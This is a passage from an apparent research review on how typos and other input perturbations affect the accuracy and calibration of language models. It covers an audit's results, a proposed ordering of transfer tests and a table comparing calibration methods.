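The heaviest typos cut accuracy on e-SNLI by 0.10 and changed 17% of the answers. The fall in accuracy is too large to be chance, but the interval for the 0.03 rise in ECE includes zero. The perturbation tests appear to have used 150 examples per task, too few to detect a rise that small. The model was also slightly underconfident on clean e-SNLI text, with 84.8% confidence and 86.3% accuracy, so accuracy could fall a little before the model became overconfident.

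Only one of the ten ECE changes in the table has an interval that clearly excludes zero. There were 30 such changes across all three tasks and two question types, and about one or two would exclude zero by chance alone. The zeros for 5% typos on HANS probably occurred because the sentences were too short for the program to alter even one word, which would mean that this condition did not test the effect of typos.

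Typos sometimes improved calibration. On true-or-false questions from HANS, the heaviest typos cut accuracy by 0.14, yet ECE fell slightly. Delaunay attributes this to the typos breaking the word matches that had made the model confidently wrong. On the emergency-room notes, even the heaviest typos changed only 2% or 3% of answers.

Larger models changed fewer answers. With 20% typos on e-SNLI, the 0.8-billion-parameter model changed 17% of its answers, Tev1-4B and Clef-Flash-9B each changed 8.3%, and Nimble-9B changed 5.0%.

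For the smallest model, moving to a harder clean dataset hurt calibration far more than any perturbation did. Its ECE was 0.037 on clean e-SNLI and 0.213 on clean HANS, where its confidence was 87.6% and its accuracy 66.3%. Delaunay says this pattern held for every model size, but the clean results don't support that. Tev1-4B had an ECE of 0.029 on e-SNLI and 0.030 on HANS, and the 27-billion-parameter model was better calibrated on HANS than on e-SNLI.

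Temperature scaling lowered the smallest model's ECE on HANS from 0.213 to 0.042, but Delaunay fitted the temperature on other HANS examples. The model needed little correction on e-SNLI, so a developer who had only that dataset would have fitted a temperature that probably left most of the overconfidence on HANS in place.

Experiments that the audit does not count as perturbations also support reserving whole families of perturbations for testing. Nimble-9B, the model least affected by typos, changed 15.2% of its multiple-choice answers when the same request also contained a second question about the text. Shuffling the options changed 11.1% of the smallest model's answers and at most 0.7% for the two 9-billion-parameter models. Neither change affects the right answer, so both belong in the prompt-format family, and good results on typos did not predict good results on them. Delaunay reports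 no ECE for either change.

### What counts as transfer

"Unseen" can mean anything from a few more typos to a different kind of problem. From the weakest evidence to the strongest, a test can use:

1. A new severity, such as typos in 20% of words after training on 10%.
2. A new generator, such as real users' typos after training on a program's, or paraphrases from a different language model.
3. A new family, such as distractors after training on typos.
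4. A new task, such as perturbed medical questions after training on perturbed film reviews.

Testing on new samples from the same perturbation program at the same severity does not measure transfer. The tests are ordered by how much a good result would prove, not by difficulty. In the audit, for example, an irrelevant sentence did less damage than heavy typos. A test on a new task also needs perturbed inputs, because clean text from a new domain tests only the change of domain.

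Perturbations from a new generator can be hard to handle. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tuned a correction to stop harmless edits from reversing the preferences of models that score replies. The correction fixed most reversals caused by inserted comments whose vocabulary was entirely new, but it did less well on paraphrases from a new rewriting model. The study counted reversals and did not measure calibration.

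The next table gives the furthest test for each of the main methods.

| Method | Furthest transfer tested | Result there |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | New family, as it needs no perturbed text | Lower ECE after light edits, little help under heavy noise |
| Label smoothing | New domain, clean text only | ECE fell on some datasets and rose on others |
| Mixup | New domain, clean text only | Studies disagree |
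| Training on character noise | New family | No added protection against missing words |
| NOVA | New generator: real search results | Lower ECE, but still high |
| Consistency loss for guard models | New generator: unseen writing styles | Fewer reversals for some verdicts, more for others |
| PGD | New family: synonyms and typos | Slightly higher accuracy, still badly overconfident |
| High-temperature training | New family: attacks not used in training | Higher accuracy on some datasets |
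| Penalty on the calibration gap | New family, mostly images | Lower ECE |
| Certificates | None: they cover only a stated set of changes | Weak guarantees, images only |
| Flip-Flop Consistency | New formats from the same collection | More agreement, calibration not measured |
| Brier reward | New task, clean text only | Lower ECE, but still large |

No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to score calibration on perturbation families that developers agree to leave out of training. Golsefid's tests cover the widest range of families and would need only a request for confidence added to each prompt. But they all come from 100 problems, so there are far fewer than 4,473 independent examples. At 80% accuracy, the standard error could be as high as 4 percentage points, so a usable benchmark would need many more original questions.
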